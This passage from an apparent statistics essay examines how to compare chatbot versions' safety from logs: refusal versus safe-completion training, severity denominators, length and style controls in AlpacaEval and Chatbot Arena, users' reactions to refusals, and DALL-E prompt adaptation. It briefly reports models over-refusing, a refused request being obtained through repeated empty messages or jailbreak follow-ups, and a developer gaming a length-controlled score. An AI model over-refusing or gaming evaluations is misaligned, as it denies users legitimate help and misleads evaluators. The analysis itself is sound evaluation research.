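GPT-5, which had this training, responded to the engineering version of the pyrotechnics request by withholding the numbers and referring the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets. Its reply began with an apology, so a keyword detector would probably count it as a refusal, just like o3's one-sentence reply. A refusal label can therefore mean different things in the two versions' logs.

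### Two comparisons on the same prompts

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture and pretraining data and were meant to differ only in their safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways, so this comparison measures the effect of the whole release. Every model answered the same safety-related prompts, about 9,000 from ChatGPT traffic, four times each, so the prompt mix needs no adjustment.

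A grading model classified the user's intent from the prompt alone. The version under test could not affect that classification, so it is safe to group replies by intent. The grader also labelled each reply safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and scored the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table shows how the safe-completion model in each pair differed from the refusal-trained one.

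| Intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness of safe replies | Production pair: safety | Production pair: helpfulness of safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use (intent unclear) | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Substantially higher |

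The controlled pair is better evidence about the training itself, and it shows a safety gain mainly on dual-use prompts. On malicious requests about illicit activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe. The larger gains in the production pair may partly come from GPT-5 being a more capable model.

OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required models to refuse anything that resembled instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one forbids replies that would make wrongdoing materially easier. A model trained on the new wording could score better with a grader that uses the same wording. Judgements from human reviewers who never saw the policy are a useful check on this. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, the reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe in the controlled pair, against 87% for the refusal-trained model.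 In the production pair, the figures were 90% and 85%. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of the controlled comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

### Severity among unsafe replies

Yuan and colleagues also graded how harmful the replies were, from negligible to high, but their main text gives the results only for unsafe replies. In both pairs, and for every kind of intent, the safe-completion model's unsafe replies were less harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

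Comparing only unsafe replies holds a descendant of the model version fixed. It has the same weakness as comparing only unrefused replies, because the two models' unsafe replies may come from different prompts. An invented example with 1,000 prompts per version shows how misleading this can be.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly unsafe replies | 80 | 20 |
| Severely unsafe replies | 20 | 10 |
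| Severe share of unsafe replies | 20% | 33% |
| Severe share of all replies | 2% | 1% |

The new version cuts mild failures by three quarters and severe failures by half, so severe failures make up a larger share of those that remain. An analyst who looks only at unsafe replies would therefore conclude that the new version's failures had become more severe, even though it produces fewer severe failures than before.

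The error can also make a new version look better than it is. If that version still gave 20 severe replies but 180 mild ones instead of 80, the severe share of its failures would fall from 20% to 10%. Its failures would look milder on average even though it had prevented none of the severe ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably of low severity for the malicious requests on which the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe. If so, those failures alone would make the average failure look milder.

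The paper's appendix avoids the problem by using all replies, safe and unsafe, as the denominator. The more severe categories shrink there too, so the paper's conclusion that the training reduces severe harm still holds. For the production pair, this also follows from the other results, because the rate of severe replies is the unsafe rate multiplied by the severe share of unsafe replies, and both fell. On the biology prompts, the moderate-or-high share of unsafe replies fell by about 66%, and GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies, so the rate of moderate-or-high replies per prompt must have fallen by more than 66%.

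The human reviewers' ratings also cover all replies. The proportion they rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower for the safe-completion model in the controlled pair and 50% lower in the production pair. These figures estimate the version effect better than the severity of the remaining unsafe replies does, but OpenAI's blog post *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents only the comparison among unsafe replies.

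A statement about the severity of failures can still be informative if severe failures are almost absent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's faster model produced significantly more violations than GPT-4o in a category of sexually exploitative content, but that staff who read the outputs found them low in severity. If none were severe, the rate of severe replies was close to zero whatever the denominator. GPT-4o's violations may have been just as mild, however, so this doesn't show that the new model was an improvement.

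Arena, a site that ranks models using people's votes and sessions, corrected the same kind of problem in two of its scores for AI agents. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, and the other measured how quickly it recovered from a failed command. Neither score gave a model credit for avoiding the mistake or failure. In September and October 2026, Arena changed the first score to cover every turn it could judge and the second to count failures per command.

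Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness scores have a similar limitation, since they cover only safe replies. This restriction is reasonable, because a model shouldn't get credit for helpful weapon instructions. Prompt selection is also unlikely to explain the largest gain, which was more than a point on malicious prompts in the controlled pair. If each model replied safely to 90% of prompts, at least 80% of prompts would have safe replies from both, and differences in the remaining prompts could account for at most a third of a point on the four-point scale. An analyst could avoid the problem by giving unsafe replies a score of zero and averaging over every prompt, as the training reward does.

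### Prompts on which both versions fail

An analyst might still want to know whether the new version fails less severely on prompts where both versions fail. This requires principal strata, which are groups of prompts defined by how each version would reply. The four strata here are prompts on which both versions would be unsafe, only the old one would, only the new one would, or neither would. A prompt's stratum doesn't depend on which version replies, so comparing severity between versions within the stratum where both would be unsafe measures the effect of the version itself.

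*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) covers principal strata and the related problem of "truncation by death". A medical trial can't measure the later quality of life of patients who die, and the survivors in its two arms may be different kinds of people. The meaningful comparison is among patients who would have survived under either treatment.

Logs don't reveal the strata because each conversation has a reply from only one version. If the old version gave an unsafe reply, the log doesn't show whether the new one would have done so too. In the example, suppose the new version is never unsafe on a prompt that the old one handled safely. All 30 of its unsafe replies then belong to the stratum where both versions fail, but the log doesn't show how severe the old version's replies to those 30 prompts would have been. The severe share in this stratum would have fallen from 67% to 33%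 if those replies included all 20 of the old version's severe failures, but risen from 0% to 33% if they were all mild.

An analyst can learn much more by sending the same prompts to both versions. A model may reply safely to a prompt on one attempt and unsafely on the next, so the prompt may not belong to a single stratum. But with four replies per prompt from each model, as in Yuan and colleagues' data, the analyst could compare severity on prompts where both models often fail.

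### Why evaluators adjust for length

The case for controlling a feature of the reply is stronger when that feature biases the judge. In 2024, developers often tested chat models with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge model compared each reply with one from a fixed reference model. A model's score was the percentage of comparisons it won. The judge favoured long replies. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 22.9% against its own usual replies when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

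They corrected for length by fitting a regression to the judge's decisions:

```
log-odds of winning = model term
                    + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation)
                    + instruction term
```

The model term measures how much better or worse the model is than the reference. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the reference model than others. The tanh function makes extra length count for less when the difference in length is already large. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to predict how often the model would win if its replies were as long as the reference model's. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

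Dubois and colleagues describe length as one of several "undesirable mediators" and want to measure the model's direct effect with length held fixed. This is the right target if the judge rewards length that adds no value, because a developer could otherwise raise a model's score by padding its replies. Correcting for length also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, Arena's earlier leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge valued length more than people did, but it doesn't show that length is worthless, since human voters also tend to prefer longer replies.

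Chatbot Arena introduced its own adjustment in August 2024. Its users saw replies from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extended the regression behind the rankings:

```
log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B
                        + γ1 × length difference
                        + γ2 × difference in headers
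                        + γ3 × difference in bold text
                        + γ4 × difference in lists
```

They divided the length difference by the combined length of the two replies, so 20 extra tokens count for more in a short reply than in a long one. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With all four features held fixed, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

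The model determines how long its reply is, so length is a mediator, although Li and colleagues call it a confounder. The length-adjusted ranking therefore estimates a direct effect.

The method is still in use in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, which includes the extension behind the site's style-controlled leaderboards. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji counts and sentiment. In May 2026 Arena added two terms after it began counting votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the reply on the left, and the other corrects for the advantage of models from the same organisation as the earlier replies in the chat. These are safer controls than length because the new reply cannot affect them.

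### What the version's coefficient means

Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, works out what the version's coefficient measures in a linear model when a descendant, such as a feature of the reply, stays in the regression. Once the other controls have blocked every back-door path between version and outcome, the coefficient on the version has three parts:

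```
coefficient = total effect − effect through the controls + unintended bias
```

Controlling for variables that the version affects adds no unintended bias if none of them is caused by the outcome or shares an uncontrolled cause with it. The version coefficient then equals the direct effect, which is the part of the version's effect that doesn't pass through the controls. If either condition fails, the coefficient will almost always differ from the direct effect.

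Suppose safety training makes replies to dual-use prompts 100 words shorter by removing operational detail, and each 100 words of such detail adds 2 points to the harm rate. The training also makes the wording more careful, which lowers the rate by another point at any length. The total effect is −3 points, of which −2 comes through length. Controlling for length gives an estimate of −1 point if nothing else affects both length and harm.

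Now suppose that more dangerous prompts lead to both longer replies and more harm, and the log doesn't record how dangerous each prompt is. The regression will overestimate the effect of length, say at 3.5 points per 100 words instead of 2. The extra 1.5 points become unintended bias in the version's coefficient:

```
+0.5 = −3 − (−2) + 1.5
```

After adjusting for length, the new version appears to increase harm by half a point, although it actually reduced harm by three points. The new version usually writes less, so when its reply is as long as one from the old version, the prompt was probably more dangerous. Holding length fixed therefore compares its replies to more dangerous prompts with the old version's replies to milder ones.

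Dubois and colleagues found that a developer could exploit a related weakness in their own correction. They cut GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except where a reply was much better than the reference model's and about as long. The model then scored 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it, because the regression attributed the losses to short replies rather than to the model. They had chosen which replies to shorten based on the quality of the originals, so that quality affected both length and the judge's decision. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

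Refusal training can produce a similar pattern without anyone trying to manipulate a score. Bare refusals are very short, so reply length partly reflects whether the model refused. Controlling for length can therefore hide part of a safety improvement, as the keyword detector did.

### When length is part of the safety training

Length is a nuisance variable in AlpacaEval because a judge can reward words that add nothing. In a safety comparison, though, the extra words may contain the details that make a reply dangerous. Yuan and colleagues point out that the risk from a biology answer depends directly on how detailed and actionable it is. Comparing replies of equal length would therefore hide part of the benefit of training a model to leave such details out.

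The error from adjusting for reply length could also differ between kinds of prompt. Safe-completion training may shorten replies to dual-use prompts by removing calculations and parts lists, but it lengthens replies to malicious prompts if it replaces one-sentence refusals with explanations and alternatives. A single length coefficient for all prompts could therefore hide an improvement on one group and exaggerate one on another.

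Hedging and refusal raise the same problem. Li and colleagues mention common refusal words as a possible feature for style control. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined votes between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Controlling for refusal words would offset some of the votes Claude lost by refusing. That might suit a comparison of answer quality alone, but in a study of safety training it would repeat the earlier error, where controlling for refusal reduced a real effect to zero.

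Length can still bias a safety grader, for example if the grader is more likely to flag a longer text whether or not it is harmful. Adding length to the regression can't separate this error from the real harm that additional detail does, and it may not fully remove the grader's bias. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that a single model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested, which may reflect remaining bias or a real difference in quality.

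Testing the grader directly is better. An analyst can add harmless text to a sample of replies and see whether the labels change, or have people check a random sample of replies from both versions to estimate the grader's error rate for each. The analyst can then correct the harm rates for those errors and leave length out of the comparison.

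## What users do after a refusal: conversation length and later prompts as controls

After a refusal, a user may give up, rephrase the request or try a jailbreak, so a version that refuses more often can change how long conversations last and what people write in them. Analysts often hold these variables fixed, for example by studying only conversations with several turns or by matching on the latest user message. How much this distorts the comparison depends on how strongly users react to refusals, which Kireyev measured in the study that supplied the WildChat refusal rates quoted earlier.

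### Refusals as a natural experiment

Chatbots generate replies partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. A request for a cartoon synopsis in which one character hypnotises another appears word for word in ten conversations with the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4-Turbo. The model refused nine times and answered once, a difference largely due to chance.

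Kireyev used this randomness to estimate whether a refusal in the first reply changes the chance that the user sends another message. The study covers 15 models in two logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The latter comes from a public demonstration site where visitors picked a model from a list. Four models appear in two samples, giving 19 model-dataset combinations, or cells. The estimates use only English conversations whose opening message had a moderation score above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there.

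Matching is the simpler of the two methods. It pairs each refused conversation with an answered one that opened with a nearly identical message, and compares how often the two groups of users continued. This discards every conversation without a close match. The main estimates therefore come from the combination of regression and weighting described earlier, a doubly robust estimator that uses the whole sample:

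```
effect = [ Σ_refused (sent − p)
           − Σ_answered e/(1 − e) × (sent − p) ] / number refused
```

Here sent is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted chance of another message if the model had answered, and e is the predicted chance of a refusal given the opening message. The first sum compares what refused users did with the prediction. The second corrects for the prediction's errors in answered conversations, giving more weight to conversations that resemble the refused ones.

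In one of the nine refused synopsis requests, p was 29% and the user left, which adds −0.29 to the total. The user who got the answer also left. The prediction for that conversation, 37%, was too high, so it adds about +0.37.

Thirteen cells had enough data for a precise estimate. Kireyev required at least 500 refusals, an effective sample of at least 100 refused conversations after weighting, and a confidence interval no wider than 12 points. The strict Llama 2 model did not qualify because its interval was too wide.

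### How many users leave

In seven of the thirteen cells, a refusal significantly reduced the chance of another message.

| Model | Effect of a refusal, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
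| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, sample enriched with risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

These effects are large, given that many users send only one message anyway. Kireyev's figures imply that a refusal cut the chance of another message from about 34% to 17% for the March 2023 GPT-4 snapshot and from about 31% to 21% for the January 2024 snapshot.

The three GPT-4 estimates shrink with each release, but this doesn't establish that users became less bothered by refusals. The estimates' intervals overlap, and each snapshot had different users, prompts and months. Kireyev's adjustment works only within each snapshot, so it doesn't account for those differences when versions are compared.

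Adjusting for the opening message mattered most for Koala-13b, an early open chat model. Users who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than those who were answered, but the adjusted estimate is −3.1 points, with an interval that includes zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply, so attributing the whole gap to refusals would overstate their effect about sevenfold.

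The only clearly positive estimate among the thirteen was +8.2 points, for the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, and clustering by user had made it very uncertain. To find out why refused users might stay, Kireyev had a judge model classify their next messages. Of the non-empty messages, 78% retried or escalated the refused request, and this share was the same across all thirteen cells. The share was even higher after answers, at 89%, because ordinary refinements of a request also count, so the 78% does not indicate unusual persistence.

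In the GPT-3.5 cell, 17.3% of the non-empty messages after a refusal used jailbreak tactics, against 4.6% after an answer. Empty messages made up 41% of all follow-ups to refusals in that cell, and no more than 5.5% in any other. An empty message makes the model reply again, and the new reply often contained the content it had just refused to give. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to +1.9 points. A group of persistent users therefore probably explains the positive figure.

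### How far to trust the estimates

The method assumes that nothing outside the opening message and its moderation score affects both refusal and continuation. Kireyev tested how strong a hidden factor would have to be to make the results lose statistical significance. In six of the thirteen cells, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched conversations. The other seven cells are more fragile. LMSYS-Chat-1M also has no timestamps or user identifiers, and its log doesn't show when visitors changed how random the replies were.

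The refusal labels are also uncertain. The two judge models agreed on 89% of first replies. When only the second judge's labels were used, all three GPT-4 effects remained significant, at −13.8, −11.8 and −6.8 points, but Vicuna-13b's shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 points, which was not significant.

Refusals also differ from each other. In the November 2023 snapshot, the drop was 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones, though the intervals overlap. A version trained on safe completions might therefore keep more users in the conversation even if it refused just as often.

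The outcome covers only the next message, so the study doesn't estimate total conversation length. Leaving a conversation also doesn't mean leaving the service. In the three largest WildChat cells, both conversations in 77–84% of matched pairs came from the same internet address, which means many people sent nearly the same request again in a new conversation. The users of both sites were unusually keen on testing chatbots, so the size of the effect may not be the same in a consumer product.

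In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 599 people to chatbots that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. Explaining the refusals helped only when they were rare, and people with a strong need for definite answers gave refusing systems lower overall ratings. The experiment measured ratings rather than drop-out, and its chatbots refused for lack of information, not for safety. Still, the results suggest that users differ in how they react to refusals, which matters a lot when comparing later turns.

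Across a whole log, the effect on conversation length may be tiny. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts refusals at about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. If a new version raised the refusal rate from 1% to 2%, and each refusal lowered the chance that the user continues by 17 points, the share of users who continue would fall by only 0.17 points. The problem is much bigger in studies of risky prompts, where versions' refusal rates can differ by tens of points.

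### Comparing only conversations that continue

If two versions refuse at different rates, the version affects how many turns a conversation has, and therefore whether it appears in a multi-turn sample. An invented example shows how restricting the comparison to multi-turn conversations can reverse a result. Each version gets 1,000 users, half persistent and half casual. The old version refuses 20% of first requests and the new one refuses 50%. After an answer, every user continues with probability 0.8. After a refusal, persistent users still continue with probability 0.8, but casual users continue with probability 0.2. Under both versions, the second reply is harmful for 5% of persistent users and 1% of casual users.

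| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent users who continue | 400 | 400 |
| Casual users who continue | 340 | 250 |
| Harmful second replies per 1,000 conversations started | 23.4 | 22.5 |
| Harmful share of second replies | 3.16% | 3.46% |

For each kind of user, the new version gives harmful second replies at the same rate as the old one, and it gives slightly fewer in total. Its overall rate among conversations that continue is higher because its refusals led 90 casual users, whose conversations were low-risk, to leave.

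Epidemiologists know this pattern as healthy worker bias. A survey of people at work can make a hazardous chemical look harmless if the exposed workers who fell ill have stopped coming in. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive formulas for its size. Let s be the share of persistent users, P and C the continuation rates of persistent and casual users, and T the overall continuation rate. For the example, their result becomes:

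```
bias = s(1 − s) × (P_new × C_old − P_old × C_new) / (T_new × T_old) × harm gap
     = 0.25 × (0.80 × 0.68 − 0.80 × 0.50) / (0.65 × 0.74) × 4 points
     = 0.30 points
```

The bias disappears if the stricter version lowers both groups' continuation rates by the same proportion, because the mix of remaining users is then the same under both versions. If refusals mostly drive away the users who would have provoked harmful replies, the bias reverses, and the multi-turn sample would make the stricter version look safer than it is.

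Kireyev's estimates give some reason to expect unequal proportions. The figures for GPT-4o imply that a refusal cut continuation by 42% in the general sample but by 29% in the one enriched with risky prompts, although both samples came from the same snapshot on the same site. The intervals around the two effects overlap slightly, so the estimates only suggest a difference.

If the log recorded which users were persistent, the analyst could compare second replies within each group and would correctly find no difference. Persistence is a baseline variable, but no log records it directly. A user's behaviour before the release, such as how often they retried refused requests, could partly substitute for it.

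Requiring conversations to have several turns can exclude much of a log. In the customer-service chats that *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes, 24.3% of conversations had only one user message. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) tracks how requests develop from the first turn to the fifth, using only conversations with at least five user messages, so the set of conversations is the same at each turn. This restriction wouldn't make two model versions comparable, because each version affects which conversations reach a fifth message.

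The same study also uses PRISM, a public dataset whose collection protocol required several turns. Such data can't show how many users would have left on their own. But if participants have to continue regardless of the reply they get, refusals can't change who remains, so the data are better suited to comparing later replies.

A version can also end conversations itself. Ensign, Fish and Sleight (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models a way to leave a conversation and found that many used it, including when they did not refuse. So two versions with the same refusal rate could still end conversations after different numbers of turns.

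### Later prompts as controls

Matching on the second user message when comparing second replies means controlling for a descendant of the version, like the toxic follow-ups in the WildChat example. An analyst may want to match because a harmless follow-up and a jailbreak are different tests, but the version's first reply affects which one the user sends. Across Kireyev's thirteen cells, 19.5% of non-empty messages after a refusal used jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5% after an answer.

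If those percentages held for the 1,000 users above, jailbreaks would make up 8.3% of second messages under the old version and 11.5% under the new one, even though both versions received the same opening requests. People who open with a jailbreak are more likely to be refused, which explains some of the gap between 19.5% and 6.5%, so the true rise would probably be smaller.

Matching on the second message also creates a selection problem. Under a permissive version, a jailbreak attempt in the second message often comes from someone who intended one from the start, while under a strict version it may come from an ordinary user annoyed by a needless refusal. Matching can therefore pair different kinds of users, who may go on to ask for different things.

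### Choosing the denominator

Restricting the comparison to first replies avoids these problems, because no user has yet reacted to the version in that conversation, but it misses everything that happens later. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a test in which users say they intend to treat themselves medically, every conversation had three turns. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one. Ranking models by their first replies didn't fully predict which would stay safe.

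*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found that 45.9% of test cases with a clean first reply led to a violation within the next three exchanges. A language model played the user, so real conversations may go differently. Still, comparing only first replies could miss a version that refuses once and then complies.

Counting harmful replies per conversation started includes later turns without selecting on who stayed. In the example, it gives the correct total effect of −0.9 harmful second replies per 1,000 starts. Per-reply rates still depend on who stayed, even when they include every reply. If none of the first replies were harmful, the harm rate over all replies would rise from 1.34% to 1.36% with the new version, despite it producing fewer harmful replies, because it also produces fewer replies in total.

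Microsoft ran into the same problem with web pages. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on the MSN homepage in which links opened in a new tab. The average loading time rose by 8.32%, although the page was no slower, because users no longer returned to it with the back button. Those quick reloads had kept the average down. In the refusal example, the casual users who left correspond to the quick reloads.

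Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting a ratio's numerator and denominator alongside it. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) gives similar advice for cases where the treatment changes the denominator. In the example, this means reporting 23.4 and 22.5 harmful second replies together with 740 and 650 continuing conversations. The conversation counts matter because a version that refused everything would give no harmful replies, but few users would stay to be helped.

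The share of conversations with at least one refusal or harmful reply also rises with conversation length. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched 450 WildChat conversations for statements such as "I cannot" and found at least one in 36.0% of those with GPT-3.5 and 27.2% of those with GPT-4. If every reply from either model had a 10% chance of containing such a statement, going from three replies to four would raise the share of conversations with at least one from 27% to 34%, which is most of the gap between the two models.

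If a version prolongs conversations and exposes more people to harm as a result, the extra exposure is part of its total effect and belongs in the conversation-level figure. A breakdown by turn can help check whether individual replies also got worse.

Controlling for the number of conversations started can also mislead, because refused users can open a new chat and try again. If 100 of the new version's users did so, the original 22.5 harmful replies would be divided by 1,100 conversations, and the rate would drop to 20.5 per 1,000, excluding any harmful replies in the new chats. Counting harmful replies per user avoids this problem, as long as the refusals don't change who uses the service in the long run.

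Dividing all harmful replies by all replies gives a per-reply rate in which someone who retries 50 times counts far more than someone who asks once. Averaging each user's own rate gives them equal weight. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) notes that the two methods can point in different directions. For second replies, a user who left after a refusal has no rate to average. Dropping such users brings back the selection on continuation, whereas a count of harmful replies per user includes them as zeros.

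### When the version changes mid-conversation

We have assumed so far that one version serves each conversation from start to finish. But a release can arrive while a chat is open, and a router can switch models between messages. To handle a release, it's better to drop all conversations that began in, say, the last week before it, because the start date is a baseline variable. Dropping only the conversations that span the release would disproportionately remove the old version's long conversations, since those are more likely to be open at the switch.

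Routing is harder to deal with because the second user message is affected by the version that wrote the first reply and is also a confounder for the version that writes the second, since the router uses it to select that version. Controlling for the message removes part of the first reply's effect, but ignoring it leaves the confounding in place.

Suppose each version writes 1,000 first replies and every user sends a second message. That message retries a refused request in 10% of conversations the old version started and 25% of those the new version started. The router sends 80% of retries to the new version and splits the other messages evenly between the two. When replying to retries, the old version gives a harmful reply 8% of the time and the new version 3%. Replies to other messages are harmful 1% of the time for both versions.

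| Comparison of second replies | Difference in harm rate, new minus old |
|---|---|
| Raw, by the version that replied | −0.04 points |
| Holding the second message fixed | −0.9 points |
| New version for the whole conversation, against old for the whole conversation | −0.2 points |

The middle figure is correct if the operator changes only the second reply. The last figure also includes the additional retries that the new version's first replies cause. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) distinguishes the effect of a message given the conversation so far, which the middle figure measures, from the effect of deploying one conversational system rather than another, which the last figure measures. A safety comparison between versions usually concerns the effect of deployment.

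G-computation can estimate the deployment effect from a log with mixed conversations. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) traces it to work by Robins in 1986 on treatments that unfold over time. The analyst first estimates how often each kind of second message follows a first reply from a given version, then how often that version's reply to each kind is harmful, and combines the two:

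```
new throughout: 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 1% = 1.5%
old throughout: 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.7%
```

With more turns, the same calculation continues message by message. If users can leave, leaving becomes one more possible response to each reply.

The method assumes that, at every turn, each version has some chance of receiving any given conversation history (overlap) and that the history captures all confounders. If a router always sends retries to the new version, there is no overlap for retries. Almost every real history is unique, so the analyst has to group histories by features such as topic or tone, and any relevant difference within a group can bias the result.

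Fresh and Shin suggest randomising at the turn. An operator could let the router choose the version for most messages but pick it at random for a small share. This removes the confounding for those messages, though the result applies only to the points in a conversation where the operator randomised. To measure the deployment effect directly, the operator would have to assign a version at random when the conversation starts and keep it to the end.

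## The DALL-E experiment: prompts that change with the model

As the WildChat case showed, even an opening message can be a descendant of the version if the user has talked to that version before. We can seldom measure from a log how much users adapt to a version, because the users and dates change along with it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to versions of an image generator and recording their prompts.

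### What the participants did

In December 2023 the team gave each participant one of 15 pictures to reproduce by describing it in text. Each participant used either OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts. Participants did not know which version they were using. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of the $4 fee. The preregistered experiment ended with 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts.

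The generator had no memory of earlier attempts, so each image depended only on the current prompt. The team generated ten images per prompt, measured each one's similarity to the target picture with a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers, and averaged the results.

Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the gap widened from attempt to attempt. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so the model caused the difference in prompts. An analyst who compared only prompts of equal length would therefore have been controlling for a descendant of the model version.

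### Four combinations of prompts and models

To find out how much the changed prompts mattered, Jahani and colleagues later sent each group's prompts to the other group's model. They also reran the original pairings, in case the models had changed since the experiment. The table shows how similar each pairing's images were to the target, relative to those from DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

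| Prompts written by users of | Images from DALL-E 2 | Images from DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Giving DALL-E 2 users' prompts to DALL-E 3 raised similarity by 0.0084, which is 51% of the total gain. Replacing those prompts with the ones DALL-E 3 users wrote added another 0.0079, or 48%. The two parts don't add up exactly to the total because the team estimated them in separate regressions. The longer prompts from DALL-E 3 users gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, where the difference of 0.0020 could easily be chance.

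In general, write rate(v, P_w) for the average outcome when version v answers the prompts that users write for version w. The total effect then splits into a model part and a prompt part:

```
total = rate(new, P_new) − rate(old, P_old)

      = [rate(new, P_old) − rate(old, P_old)]    model part
      + [rate(new, P_new) − rate(new, P_old)]    prompt part
```

This holds the old prompts fixed while the model changes. Holding the new prompts fixed is equally valid:

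```
total = [rate(new, P_new) − rate(old, P_new)]    model part
      + [rate(old, P_new) − rate(old, P_old)]    prompt part
```

For DALL-E, the model part is now 0.0144 and the prompt part 0.0020, so the users' contribution falls from about half of the gain to about an eighth. The 0.006 that moves from the prompt part to the model part comes from combining detailed prompts with a model that can follow them. Neither change produces it alone, so the experiment gives no basis for assigning it to either.

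In a safety comparison, the split that holds the old prompts fixed shows what the new version would have done if users hadn't reacted to it. The split that holds the new prompts fixed shows what would happen if the operator brought the old version back before users readjusted.

In a second experiment, in 2025, Jahani and colleagues asked 1,857 people to design a logo from a short brief. DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but the changed prompts explained only 7% of the improvement, and even that could have been due to chance. An analyst who finds that prompts became longer after a release therefore can't tell from that alone how much of the version effect comes from the changed prompts.

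### Controlled and natural direct effects

The model part is a direct effect with the prompts held fixed. There are two kinds, depending on how the analyst fixes them. A controlled direct effect gives everybody the same prompt p. A natural direct effect gives each user the prompt they would have written for the old version:

```
controlled direct effect at p = rate(new, p) − rate(old, p)
natural direct effect         = rate(new, P_old) − rate(old, P_old)
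```

*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) credits the natural direct effect to Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001). *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls the effect defined here the "pure" natural direct effect and the version that holds the new prompts fixed the "total" one.

Without a replay, estimating either kind of effect requires assumptions. For the controlled effect, *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) treats the version and the prompt as one joint exposure. The analyst has to assume overlap, and also that no unrecorded variable influences both the outcome and either the version or the prompt. The second assumption is more plausible for language models than in most fields if the control is the complete text the model received, because a user's intent can affect the reply only through that text. It is much less plausible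 if the control is a topic label or a risk score, because intent also shapes the parts of the prompt that the label or score leaves out.

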